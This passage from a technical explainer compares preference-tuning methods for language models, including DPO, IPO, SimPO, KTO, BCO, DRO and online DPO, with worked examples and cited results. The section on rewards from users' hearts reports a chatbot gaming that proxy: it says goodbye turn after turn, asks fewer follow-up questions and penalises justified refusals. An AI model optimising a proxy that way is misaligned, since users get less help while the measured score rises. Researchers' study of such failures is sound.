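The IPO experiments used only a handful of abstract options, and the evidence from language models is mixed. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025), IPO's squared loss beat DPO's logistic loss on a summarisation task. The paper's explanation is that the squared loss stays equally curved everywhere, while the logistic loss flattens out as the margin grows. But in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), IPO did worse than DPO with two Mistral models. On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges responses against its own, IPO's length-corrected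 win rates were 11.8% and 20.3%, compared with 15.1% and 26.8% for DPO.

IPO does not limit drift directly either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities can still move far from their reference values if they move together.

### What β does in DPO

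In RLHF, β weights the penalty on the policy's drift from the reference, which is measured during training. DPO doesn't measure drift and uses β only to scale the margin on a fixed set of preference pairs. The margin is the change in the preferred response's log-probability relative to the reference, minus the same change for the rejected response. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and training fits them exactly, the margin equals the difference in reward divided by β, so a difference of 1 produces a margin of 1 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.1. Under these conditions, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference, as in RLHF. Lambert goes further and describes β as setting the KL distance explicitly.

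Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that this can fail in real training, which stops before reaching an exact fit. The gradient with respect to the margin Δ has size β · σ(−βΔ), so β has two effects. The β inside σ sets how wide the margin must be before the update fades, and the β in front scales each step, much like a learning rate. A small β therefore allows a wide margin but also slows the policy's progress towards it.

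Suppose the labels are unanimous and training effectively stops when the gradient falls below a small threshold c. The final margin is then

Δ = (1/β) · log( β/c − 1 )

If β is below 2c, the gradient is too weak from the start to move the policy away from the reference. Above 2c, the margin grows with β, peaks when β is about 4.6c, and then shrinks. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent. The policy barely moved at the smallest values of β. The KL divergence reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01.

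This may explain why researchers describe β in opposite ways. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) associates a small β with staying close to the reference, which is true to the left of the peak. It gives each pair its own β, higher for clear errors of safety or fact than for differences of style. The paper also proves that this differs from giving some pairs more weight, because a weight changes the size of a pair's update but not the margin at which the update fades.

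Most DPO runs are probably to the right of the peak, because they typically use Adam. This optimiser divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the factor of β in the gradient. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation is nearly complete for β between 0.01 and 0.2, the usual range. When he used a version of Adam, the policy stalled only at far smaller values of β, around one in a million.

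A sweep of β by Liu and colleagues partly fits the usual view of the parameter. Their Mistral model scored 7.6 on AlpacaEval 2 before DPO. After DPO, it scored 14.0 at β = 0.1, 16.3 at β = 0.01 and 12.4 at β = 0.005. Their Tulu 2 model did best at β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. For both models, the best value was well below the common default of 0.1 but not far above values that did damage.

The loss is a poor guide to how far the policy has moved, because it depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one that had twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 percentage points. He suggests dividing the loss by β and shifting it to start at zero. This leaves the optimum unchanged, removes β from the front of the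 gradient and makes losses comparable between runs. He does not claim that this change trains better models than well-tuned DPO. To measure the drift, developers still have to sample from the policy.

### Methods without a reference policy

Some offline methods drop the reference policy as well. The best known is SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token. Its loss is

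−log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the length of a response in tokens and γ is a target for how far the preferred response should lead. The division by length matters because a long response has a low total log-probability even if every token in it is likely. Without it, the models wrote longer and worse responses.

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO's score to match how a model generates text, which doesn't involve a reference model. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. In their tests, SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.

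SimPO has no KL term, so it does not optimise the RLHF objective. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model stayed low anyway, which they attribute partly to a small learning rate and varied data. Other reference-free methods, such as ORPO and CPO, add a supervised loss on the preferred response to keep training stable.

It is unclear whether dropping the reference model improves quality by itself. When Liu and colleagues removed it from DPO without adding length normalisation or a supervised loss, the result did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β. DPO tuned this way also outperformed ORPO, although an earlier comparison had favoured ORPO. In Agarwal and colleagues' summarisation experiments, removing the reference model made the policy slightly but consistently worse.

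## When the two methods agree and when they differ

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, and under ideal conditions they reach the same policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove this for a reward model and a policy that can express the same rewards, if both methods optimise exactly. Real training departs from these conditions. Even when they hold, the data may allow several equally good solutions, and the theorem doesn't determine which one each method finds.

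### The equivalence theorem

Both methods minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on the same labels, RLHF over reward models and DPO over implicit rewards. If both cover the same set of rewards, they find the same best one, up to a constant for each prompt. RLHF then uses reinforcement learning to find the optimal policy for this reward. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so this is the policy DPO has already found.

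The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- **Matching classes.** The reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express through its log-probabilities.
- **A flexible enough policy.** The best solution among all possible policies is one that the language model can represent.
- **Exact optimisation.** DPO and both stages of RLHF reach their optimum. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) proves a similar equivalence on the condition that the reward loss has a minimum at all. With unanimous labels it has none.

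Under the assumptions above, the two methods agree regardless of the number of labels, because both minimise the same loss on the same data. Swamy and colleagues use information theory to argue that training a reward model first can lose information but cannot create any. The reward model learns only from the labels, and the policy's own samples contain no new human judgements. Yet on-policy training usually performs better in experiments, which a later section covers, so at least one assumption must matter in practice.

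### Responses missing from the data

Coverage is not on the list either, although it is a common explanation for the gap between the two methods. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset compares only A and B. Labellers prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. At β = 1, DPO reaches its lowest possible loss, 0.58, whenever the ratio of A to B has grown by a factor of 2.72. Both policies in this table meet that condition:

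| | A | B | C (unseen) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0 |
| **Policy 1** | 0.716 | 0.264 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
| **Policy 2** | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 3.2 |

Policy 2 gives C 90% of the time. The DPO loss is the same for both policies because C appears in none of the judged pairs.

A reward model has the same ambiguity, because any score for C fits the labels equally well. The equivalence therefore holds even when coverage is poor, since both methods have the same set of optimal solutions, but they may arrive at different solutions within that set.

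Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain why RLHF tends to choose more safely. Reward models give bounded scores in practice, say between −R and R. The trained policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference, which pays no penalty, so β times its KL divergence cannot exceed the reward it has gained. The gain is at most 2R, which means that

KL(π || π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

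With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 1, the limit is 2 nats, which rules out Policy 2. In the worst case, the reward model wrongly gives C the top score of 1. The scores of A and B must differ by 1, so the lowest they can be is 0 and −1. Even then, the optimal policy gives C a probability of only 7.5%.

RLHF measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, so the penalty applies as soon as the policy starts generating C. DPO has no comparable limit, because it never computes Policy 2's implicit reward for C, which is 3.8.

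Song and colleagues turn this into a performance guarantee. A method's shortfall from the best possible objective is at most proportional to the root-mean-square error of its reward on the reference's responses, multiplied by a coverage constant. For DPO, this constant is the largest factor by which any policy could raise a response's probability above the reference's. In the example it is 50, because a policy could raise C's probability from 0.02 to 1. For RLHF, the constant is the largest such factor among policies within the KL limit.

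The KL limit is weak protection by itself. A limit of two nats would allow a policy to assign 10% probability to a response that the reference produces less than once in ten billion samples. The negative result for DPO is also limited, since it shows only that a bad policy can fit the data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, question whether DPO would ever produce the policy in Song and colleagues' proof. Training starts from the reference, and no term in the loss rewards C directly, so C can gain probability only as a side effect of updates to A and B.

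In practice, DPO drifts far from the reference model. When Song and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise text, its KL divergence from the reference ended at 69 nats. Adding a KL penalty on the policy's own samples reduced this to 49 nats and improved the summaries.

### A policy that cannot express the reward

Gopalan and colleagues found that DPO can fail even with full coverage, unlimited labels and exact optimisation. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards cover only a small part of all possible rewards. If the true reward lies outside that part, DPO fits the implicit reward whose predicted choices best match the labellers'. This fit weights each pair of responses by how many times it appears in the dataset, so the result depends on the dataset's composition.

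In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference gives all three the same probability. The policy has a single weight θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It can favour A or B, but it cannot raise both above C. The table works this out at β = 1 for three datasets, each with unlimited labels:

| | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Mean reward |
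|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| **DPO, almost all pairs A–C** | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| **DPO, almost all pairs A–B** | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| **DPO, equal numbers of all pairs** | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| **RLHF, accurate reward model** | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

When almost every comparison is between A and C, DPO correctly learns that A beats C. But this policy can only raise A's probability relative to C's by raising θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best response. The trained policy is therefore worse than the reference. RLHF avoids this because its reward model can learn all three rewards from even a small share of the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then finds the best θ for them.

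This is consistent with Song and colleagues' proof that full coverage is sufficient for DPO. Their proof assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on the reference's responses, and the one-weight policy cannot meet that assumption.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, and a penalty pushes them toward values that would not change the policy RLHF finds. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The theory behind AuxDPO assumes that β is large enough that the policy barely changes. The experiment does not establish that misspecification caused DPO's weak result.

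### When the reward model is the weaker one

The example favours RLHF because only the policy is limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods in all four cases, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. It judges each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
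|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express π\*** | Both reach π* | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win; equal if the classes match |

If only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimises the wrong reward, while DPO can still fit the labels directly. If both the reward model and the policy are limited (the bottom right cell) and their classes match, the two methods give the same wrong result, for the same reason as in the equivalence theorem. Training DPO on fresh pairs from the current policy can then beat both methods. If only the policy is limited, this training cannot always close the gap between DPO and RLHF, even with sampling designed to make DPO imitate the RLHF objective.

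Shi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to compare RLHF with DPO on fresh pairs. RLHF did better when they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. DPO also did better under both restrictions, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

It is hard to tell which case describes a large language model. Developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but the smaller model is not necessarily the more limited one, because a reward can be much easier to represent than the policy that maximises it.

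### Why a reward can be easier to learn

Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward is 1 if the second token is "yes" and 0 otherwise. The reward model has to learn one rule about the second token. The policy also has to choose a first token that makes "yes" likely. If the reference continues with "yes" 90% of the time after token a and 10% of the time after token b, the optimal policy at β = 1 multiplies the odds of a over b by

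(0.9 · e + 0.1) / (0.1 · e + 0.9) ≈ 2.2

Although the reward does not depend on the first token, the optimal policy changes the reference's probability of that token by an amount that depends on how the reference would continue. In a long response, the policy has to learn such an adjustment at every token. Swamy and colleagues compare this to a maze. A few successful routes can teach a reward model that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

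DPO has to learn all these adjustments from the preference data, while RLHF learns the simpler reward from the data and then uses computation to find the policy. Swamy and colleagues consider this the best explanation for RLHF's advantage. It is consistent with their theorem because, they suggest, training tends to lead neural networks to simple functions, so RLHF in effect searches a smaller set of rewards than DPO does. With enough labels, the advantage should disappear.

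Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for two-token responses. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, but the DPO policy generally depends on all d. With n labelled pairs, the squared error of a suitable reward model shrinks at a rate of k · log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks at a rate of d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model's rate is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. Achieving the reward model's rate requires an estimator that searches for sparse solutions, which takes a lot of computation, and the proof does not directly extend to longer responses. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models also predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards when data was scarce.

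### Does equivalence depend on the reference?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. They argue that the two methods optimise the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula for π*, this requires

log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

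A reference that strongly favours the rejected response violates the condition. For example, if the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.2, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the left side is log 0.05, or about −3.0, and the right side is −2. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e², or about 7.4. The reference odds are 20 to 1 against that response, so the optimum still favours the rejected response by about 2.7 to 1.

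According to Yang and colleagues, DPO then pursues a different goal, because it tries to improve on the reference without limit. With exact preference probabilities, this is incorrect. With a reward gap of 1, labellers split 73% to 27%, so the expected DPO loss for the pair, with margin Δ, is

−0.73 · log σ(0.5 · Δ) − 0.27 · log σ(−0.5 · Δ)

The DPO loss is lowest when σ(0.5 · Δ) = 0.73, so Δ = 2. DPO therefore also multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e², which leaves the odds at 2.7 to 1 in favour of the rejected response. If the dataset covers all responses in this way and the policy is flexible enough, π* is the only policy that minimises the DPO loss, whether or not the reference meets the condition.

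The problem is in the half of the proof meant to show that π* is not optimal for DPO when the condition fails. Yang and colleagues widen the margin slightly and observe that the loss falls, but this counts the preferred response as the winner every time. The same step works when the condition holds, so it would show that π* is never DPO's optimum. Elsewhere in their appendix, they give a formula for DPO's optimum identical to the one for RLHF.

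The remaining difference between the methods comes from the labels. If ten labellers split 8 to 2, the policy that minimises the DPO loss favours the rejected response by 1.25 to 1, and if they split 7 to 3, by 3.7 to 1. RLHF would reach the same ratios with a reward model that fitted those labels exactly. If the dataset records only one label for the pair, DPO has no finite optimum and ends up favouring the preferred response, however good or bad the reference was.

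Yang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the difference comes from the labels. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and β = 0.1, 45.5% of their preference pairs violated the condition. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-probability gap between the two responses had a standard deviation of 47 nats. Whether a pair meets the condition therefore depends almost entirely on which response the reference model assigns the higher probability, which is close to 50/50 for long responses. An average reward gap of 0.02 would also mean that labellers split about 50.5 to 49.5. RLHF would then barely change the odds between the two responses, while DPO treats every recorded preference as certain.

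Their practical concern is more convincing. DPO's updates fade as the margin grows, so training may stop while the policy still favours the rejected response. In the worked example, the weight on the update falls from 0.5 to 0.18 by the time the two responses are equally likely. If the reference favours the rejected response by 47 nats and β is 0.1, the weight is below 0.01 at that same point.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimization, adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for favouring preferred responses. In the loss, this term becomes an extra margin that DPO has to reach. This changes the goal, because standard RLHF would allow the 2.7 to 1 ratio. On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised the length-corrected win rate from DPO's 25.1% to 26.6%. The gain was larger when the researchers first made the reference model worse by training it on rejected responses from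 20% of the data. In that test, which used a newer judge, DPO scored 17.2% and the constrained method 27.6%. The extra margin evidently helps when the reference is poor, but these results do not show that the theorem is correct.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and describes it as benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses also fall sharply on test data.

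The DPO loss permits both probabilities to fall, and its gradient shows when they will. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l, which changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

|g_w|² − g_w · g_l

A DPO update lowers the preferred response's log-probability when the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities, g_w and g_l, point in similar directions and g_l is sufficiently larger. This happens because the update lowers the rejected response's probability by changing weights that the preferred response also depends on. For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected one's falls by 3, so the margin still grows by 2.

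It can be correct for the probability of a preferred response to fall, because that response was compared with only one other and a third may be better than both. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the RLHF optimum at β = 0.5 lowers the probability of the response with reward 1 from 30% to 16%, although labellers prefer it to the response with reward 0.

Song and colleagues show that this can happen even when the best response is missing from the data. In a simplified version of their example, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^2θ, starting from one third each. The dataset compares only A and B, and B's reward is higher by 1. At β = 1, DPO sets θ = 1:

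| | A | B (preferred) | C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **After** | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

If C is better than B by as much as B is better than A, the policy DPO produces is the RLHF optimum, and DPO has generalised correctly from A and B to C. If C is terrible, the same training on the same data produces a terrible policy. A reward model with the same structure would have the same error.

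Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. DPO and on-policy training both lowered the probability of preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. When they removed the shared features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but could favour bad ones over good ones.

Some remedies protect the preferred response directly. DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference, and other methods add a supervised loss on it. In Gopalan and colleagues' test on MMLU-Pro, DPOP scored 33%, compared with 27% for DPO and 39% for AuxDPO. This protection can also block useful learning. In the example with A, B and C, B's probability is highest at the start, so a strict ban on lowering it would keep the policy at the reference even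 if C were the best response. A KL penalty on the policy's own samples lets B's probability fall but limits how much probability can move to responses the reference rarely gives.

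## Methods that mix the two designs

Some methods take one feature from standard RLHF and one from DPO. KTO, BCO and DRO learn from a fixed dataset of individually labelled responses, while online and iterative DPO learn from pairs of responses generated by a recent version of the policy.

### Offline training without pairs

Chatbot users seldom compare two answers to the same question, but they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that single ratings are therefore far more plentiful than comparisons, which usually come from paid raters.

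DPO cannot use ratings of single responses because, under the optimal policy, a response's implicit reward differs from its reward by β · log Z(x), and this term cancels only between two responses to the same prompt. A method that uses single ratings therefore needs something else to compare the implicit reward with. In the formulas below, ℓ is a response's log-ratio, log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), so the implicit reward is β · ℓ.

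### KTO

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes its comparison from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. People see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, become less sensitive further away from it, and mind losses more than equal gains. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply this to single responses. The value of an example is

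λ_D · σ( β · (ℓ − z₀) ) if its label is good

λ_U · σ( β · (z₀ − ℓ) ) if its label is bad

and training maximises the average value. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad examples count.

The reference point z₀ replaces the missing second response. In principle, it is the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Measuring this by sampling from the policy would be slow, so KTO estimates a single z₀ from each batch and uses it for every example. It pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. If training raises a good response's log-ratio in a way that also moves the policy far from the reference, z₀ rises too and the value barely improves.

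A KTO training step moves the weights along ∇log π(y|x) for a good example and against it for a bad one. With u = β · (ℓ − z₀), the step size is proportional to σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), which is 0.25 at u = 0, 0.10 at u = ±2 and 0.02 at u = ±4. KTO therefore barely learns from a good example that the policy scores far too low, whereas DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this a benefit because such examples are often mislabelled. However, KTO may also learn little from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

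The reference point affects the size of an update but not its direction. Suppose 60% of users like a response, 40% dislike it, and λ_D = λ_U. The average update is proportional to 0.6 − 0.4, so it raises the response's probability however high that probability already is. Standard RLHF stops at π*, but KTO has no such stopping point and relies on shrinking updates and a limited training run to limit the increase. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO settles disagreements in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness.

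For unbalanced data, "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends choosing the weights on good and bad examples, λ_D and λ_U, so that λ_D times the number of good examples is 1 to 1.5 times λ_U times the number of bad ones. If there is one good example for every ten bad ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D is between 10 and 15. The paper suggests giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones when avoiding harm matters most, as in reducing toxicity.

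The KTO experiments split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two methods scored almost the same.

When pairs are split, KTO may still benefit from seeing both responses to a prompt. To test this, the researchers used KTO to train Mistral-7B on only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The model beat the dataset's target responses 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so the result is stronger evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it outperforms DPO. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded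 90% of the good examples.

### When to prefer KTO to DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, especially if good and bad examples are unequal in number. For preference pairs, they expect DPO to work better if the labels have little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit. A lower β and more passes over the data reduce that risk. They recommend KTO for noisier data, which in their view includes most public preference datasets.

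Part of their argument is that DPO's optimal policy can favour a response that only a minority prefers, if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough. This is true, but so can the RLHF optimum, as in the earlier example where the rejected response stayed ahead by 2.7 to 1. This behaviour is a fault only if the developer does not want the policy to stay close to the reference.

### BCO

Binary classifier optimization (BCO) treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that predicts whether a response earned a thumbs-up. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024), the starting point is an inequality. For implicit rewards r_w and r_l of a preferred and a rejected response,

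−log σ(r_w − r_l) < −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

The left side is the DPO loss and the right side is the classifier's loss. The inequality holds because the right side equals log( (1 + e^(−r_w)) · (1 + e^(r_l)) ), and multiplying out the brackets gives 1 + e^(r_l − r_w), the expression inside the DPO loss's logarithm, plus the positive terms e^(−r_w) and e^(r_l). Lowering the classifier's loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Each term in the classifier's loss depends on only one response, so the two responses no longer have to come as a pair.

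The classifier's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but it can be far too high. If r_w = −1 and r_l = −3, the policy ranks the pair correctly and the DPO loss is 0.13, but the classifier's loss is 1.36 because the good response has a negative reward. BCO subtracts a shift δ from both rewards. The best shift for this pair is the midpoint, −2, which reduces the classifier's loss to 0.63. When the data isn't paired, BCO uses the midpoint between the average implicit reward of the good examples and that of the bad ones.

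The two kinds of example may also come from different prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-down labels will be on code, and training could make all code less likely. BCO corrects for this by giving each bad example the weight

w(x) = P(thumbs-up | x) / P(thumbs-down | x)

which a small classifier estimates from the prompt alone. If prompts like this one earn a thumbs-up 20% of the time, the weight is 0.25. The final loss is −log σ(β · ℓ − δ) for a good example and −w(x) · log σ(δ − β · ℓ) for a bad one.

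Jung and colleagues simulated user feedback by taking GPT-3.5's responses in UltraFeedback and counting only the top helpfulness score as a thumbs-up. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on these labels beat GPT-3.5's responses 12.2% of the time with the plain classifier loss, 13.8% with the shift, 14.8% with the prompt weights and 16.2% with both.

On ordinary preference data, BCO did about as well as DPO, while KTO achieved only about half of DPO's gain on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. This contradicts the results of Ethayarajh and colleagues, perhaps partly because Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, a fifth of the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. The losses also differ in shape, since BCO's logarithm keeps the gradient large on examples that the policy gets badly wrong. When Ethayarajh and colleagues put a logarithm into KTO, its GSM8K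 score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Neither loss is clearly better on this evidence.

Binary labels can also come from data that nobody rated. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) personalises a model by treating one user's past writing as good examples and other people's writing as bad ones. Much of what other people write would also suit the user, so the method subtracts an estimate of this overlap from the loss on the bad examples.

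### DRO

KTO and BCO compare every response in a batch with one number, although β · log Z(x) differs between prompts. Direct reward optimisation (DRO), the method that Richemond and colleagues propose, instead trains a second network V(x) to predict this term for each prompt. Its loss is

½ · ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β · ℓ )²

where r(x, y) is the recorded score, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. In the earlier example with three responses, each log-ratio under the optimal policy at β = 1 is 1.03 below the reward, so V(x) = 1.03 makes the loss zero for all three. Richemond and colleagues prove that π* and β · log Z(x) are the only solution, provided the dataset covers the same responses as the reference policy.

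Using the same V for all prompts would cause errors. Suppose every response to a second prompt has a reward of 0, so the correct V for that prompt is 0, but the method uses 0.5 for both prompts. The loss would then push the log-ratio of every recorded response to the second prompt towards −0.5, shifting probability to responses outside the dataset.

DRO is closer to standard RLHF than its squared loss suggests. Its update moves the weights along

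( r(x, y) − β · ℓ − V(x) ) · ∇log π(y|x)

which is the REINFORCE update, with V(x) as the baseline for the penalised reward. The difference is that the responses come from a fixed dataset. A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only for the policy's own samples, so here a wrong V biases the update. For the same reason, the penalty no longer gives the gradient of the reverse KL.

The researchers tested DRO on T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With another language model as the judge, DRO's responses beat KTO's 63% of the time on the smaller model and 58% on the larger. The comparison favours DRO somewhat, because it trained on the full scores in UltraFeedback while KTO used only whether each score was above the batch average. DRO also uses more memory than KTO, because it worked much better when V had its own network than when V shared one with the policy.

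*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that DRO is also limited by treating a whole response as one action, which keeps it from making efficient use of separate rewards for each step of an argument.

| | Label | What replaces the second response | Extra model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KTO** | Good or bad | Estimated KL divergence, one per batch | None |
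| **BCO** | Good or bad | Midpoint between good and bad examples' average implicit rewards | Small prompt classifier |
| **DRO** | Any score | Learned value for each prompt | Value network |

### Reward models from users' reactions

Unpaired labels can also train a reward model for on-policy RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the hearts that users left on responses from its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated more strongly with users returning in their second week.

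Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Most users never react to anything, so a missing heart is weak evidence against a response. The researchers built a dataset of a million responses, 10% of which had a heart, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict which responses had one. They then used the model's prediction as the reward.

A heart may also reflect the user's mood or the earlier conversation rather than the response. To measure how much information is lost without pairs, Han and colleagues kept one random response from each pair in a public preference dataset and labelled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these labels was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response in new pairs than one trained on the full pairs. The gap shrank with more data and was marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

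The loss is probably small partly because some reward model errors don't change the optimal policy. For example, the optimal policy stays the same if the reward model adds a point to every response to a cheerful prompt.

The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The policy generated four responses to each prompt and was trained on the best one, with a KL penalty. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

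| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| **0.1** | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| **0.3** | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. A 28% increase on a rate of 0.1% is about one extra heart per 3,600 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%.

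The responses became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model also learned to end conversations. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

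Before this training, the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual heart rates of ten earlier chatbot versions. Its predictions about hearts remained roughly right afterwards, as the heart rate did rise. The trouble was that hearts measure only part of what makes a response good. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, but did not test this. (A later section covers a related problem with GPT-4o.)

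### Online DPO

Online DPO keeps DPO's paired loss but replaces the fixed dataset with the policy's own responses:

1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt.
2. A judge picks the better one.
3. The system takes a DPO step on the pair.
4. It discards the pair and repeats with the updated policy.

The judge can be a reward model or a general language model with written instructions. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model and calls the method online AI feedback (OAIF). Developers can change what OAIF rewards by rewriting the judge's instructions, without training a new reward model. Guo and colleagues found that OAIF beat both offline methods and RLHF in human evaluations on several tasks. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the procedure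 also works with other paired losses, such as IPO's.

With two responses per prompt, online DPO looks very similar to RLOO, but it usually discards how much their rewards differ. Suppose a reward model scores the responses 1.2 and 0.9, and the policy has already reached π*, so their implicit rewards also differ by 0.3. RLOO's advantages are then zero. A judge that always picks the higher score labels the first response the winner, while the implicit rewards give it only a 57% chance of winning. At β = 0.1, DPO therefore still raises the first response's log-probability with a weight of 0.1 · (1 − 0.57), or about 0.04. The update would average zero if the judge picked the first response with probability 57%, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies.

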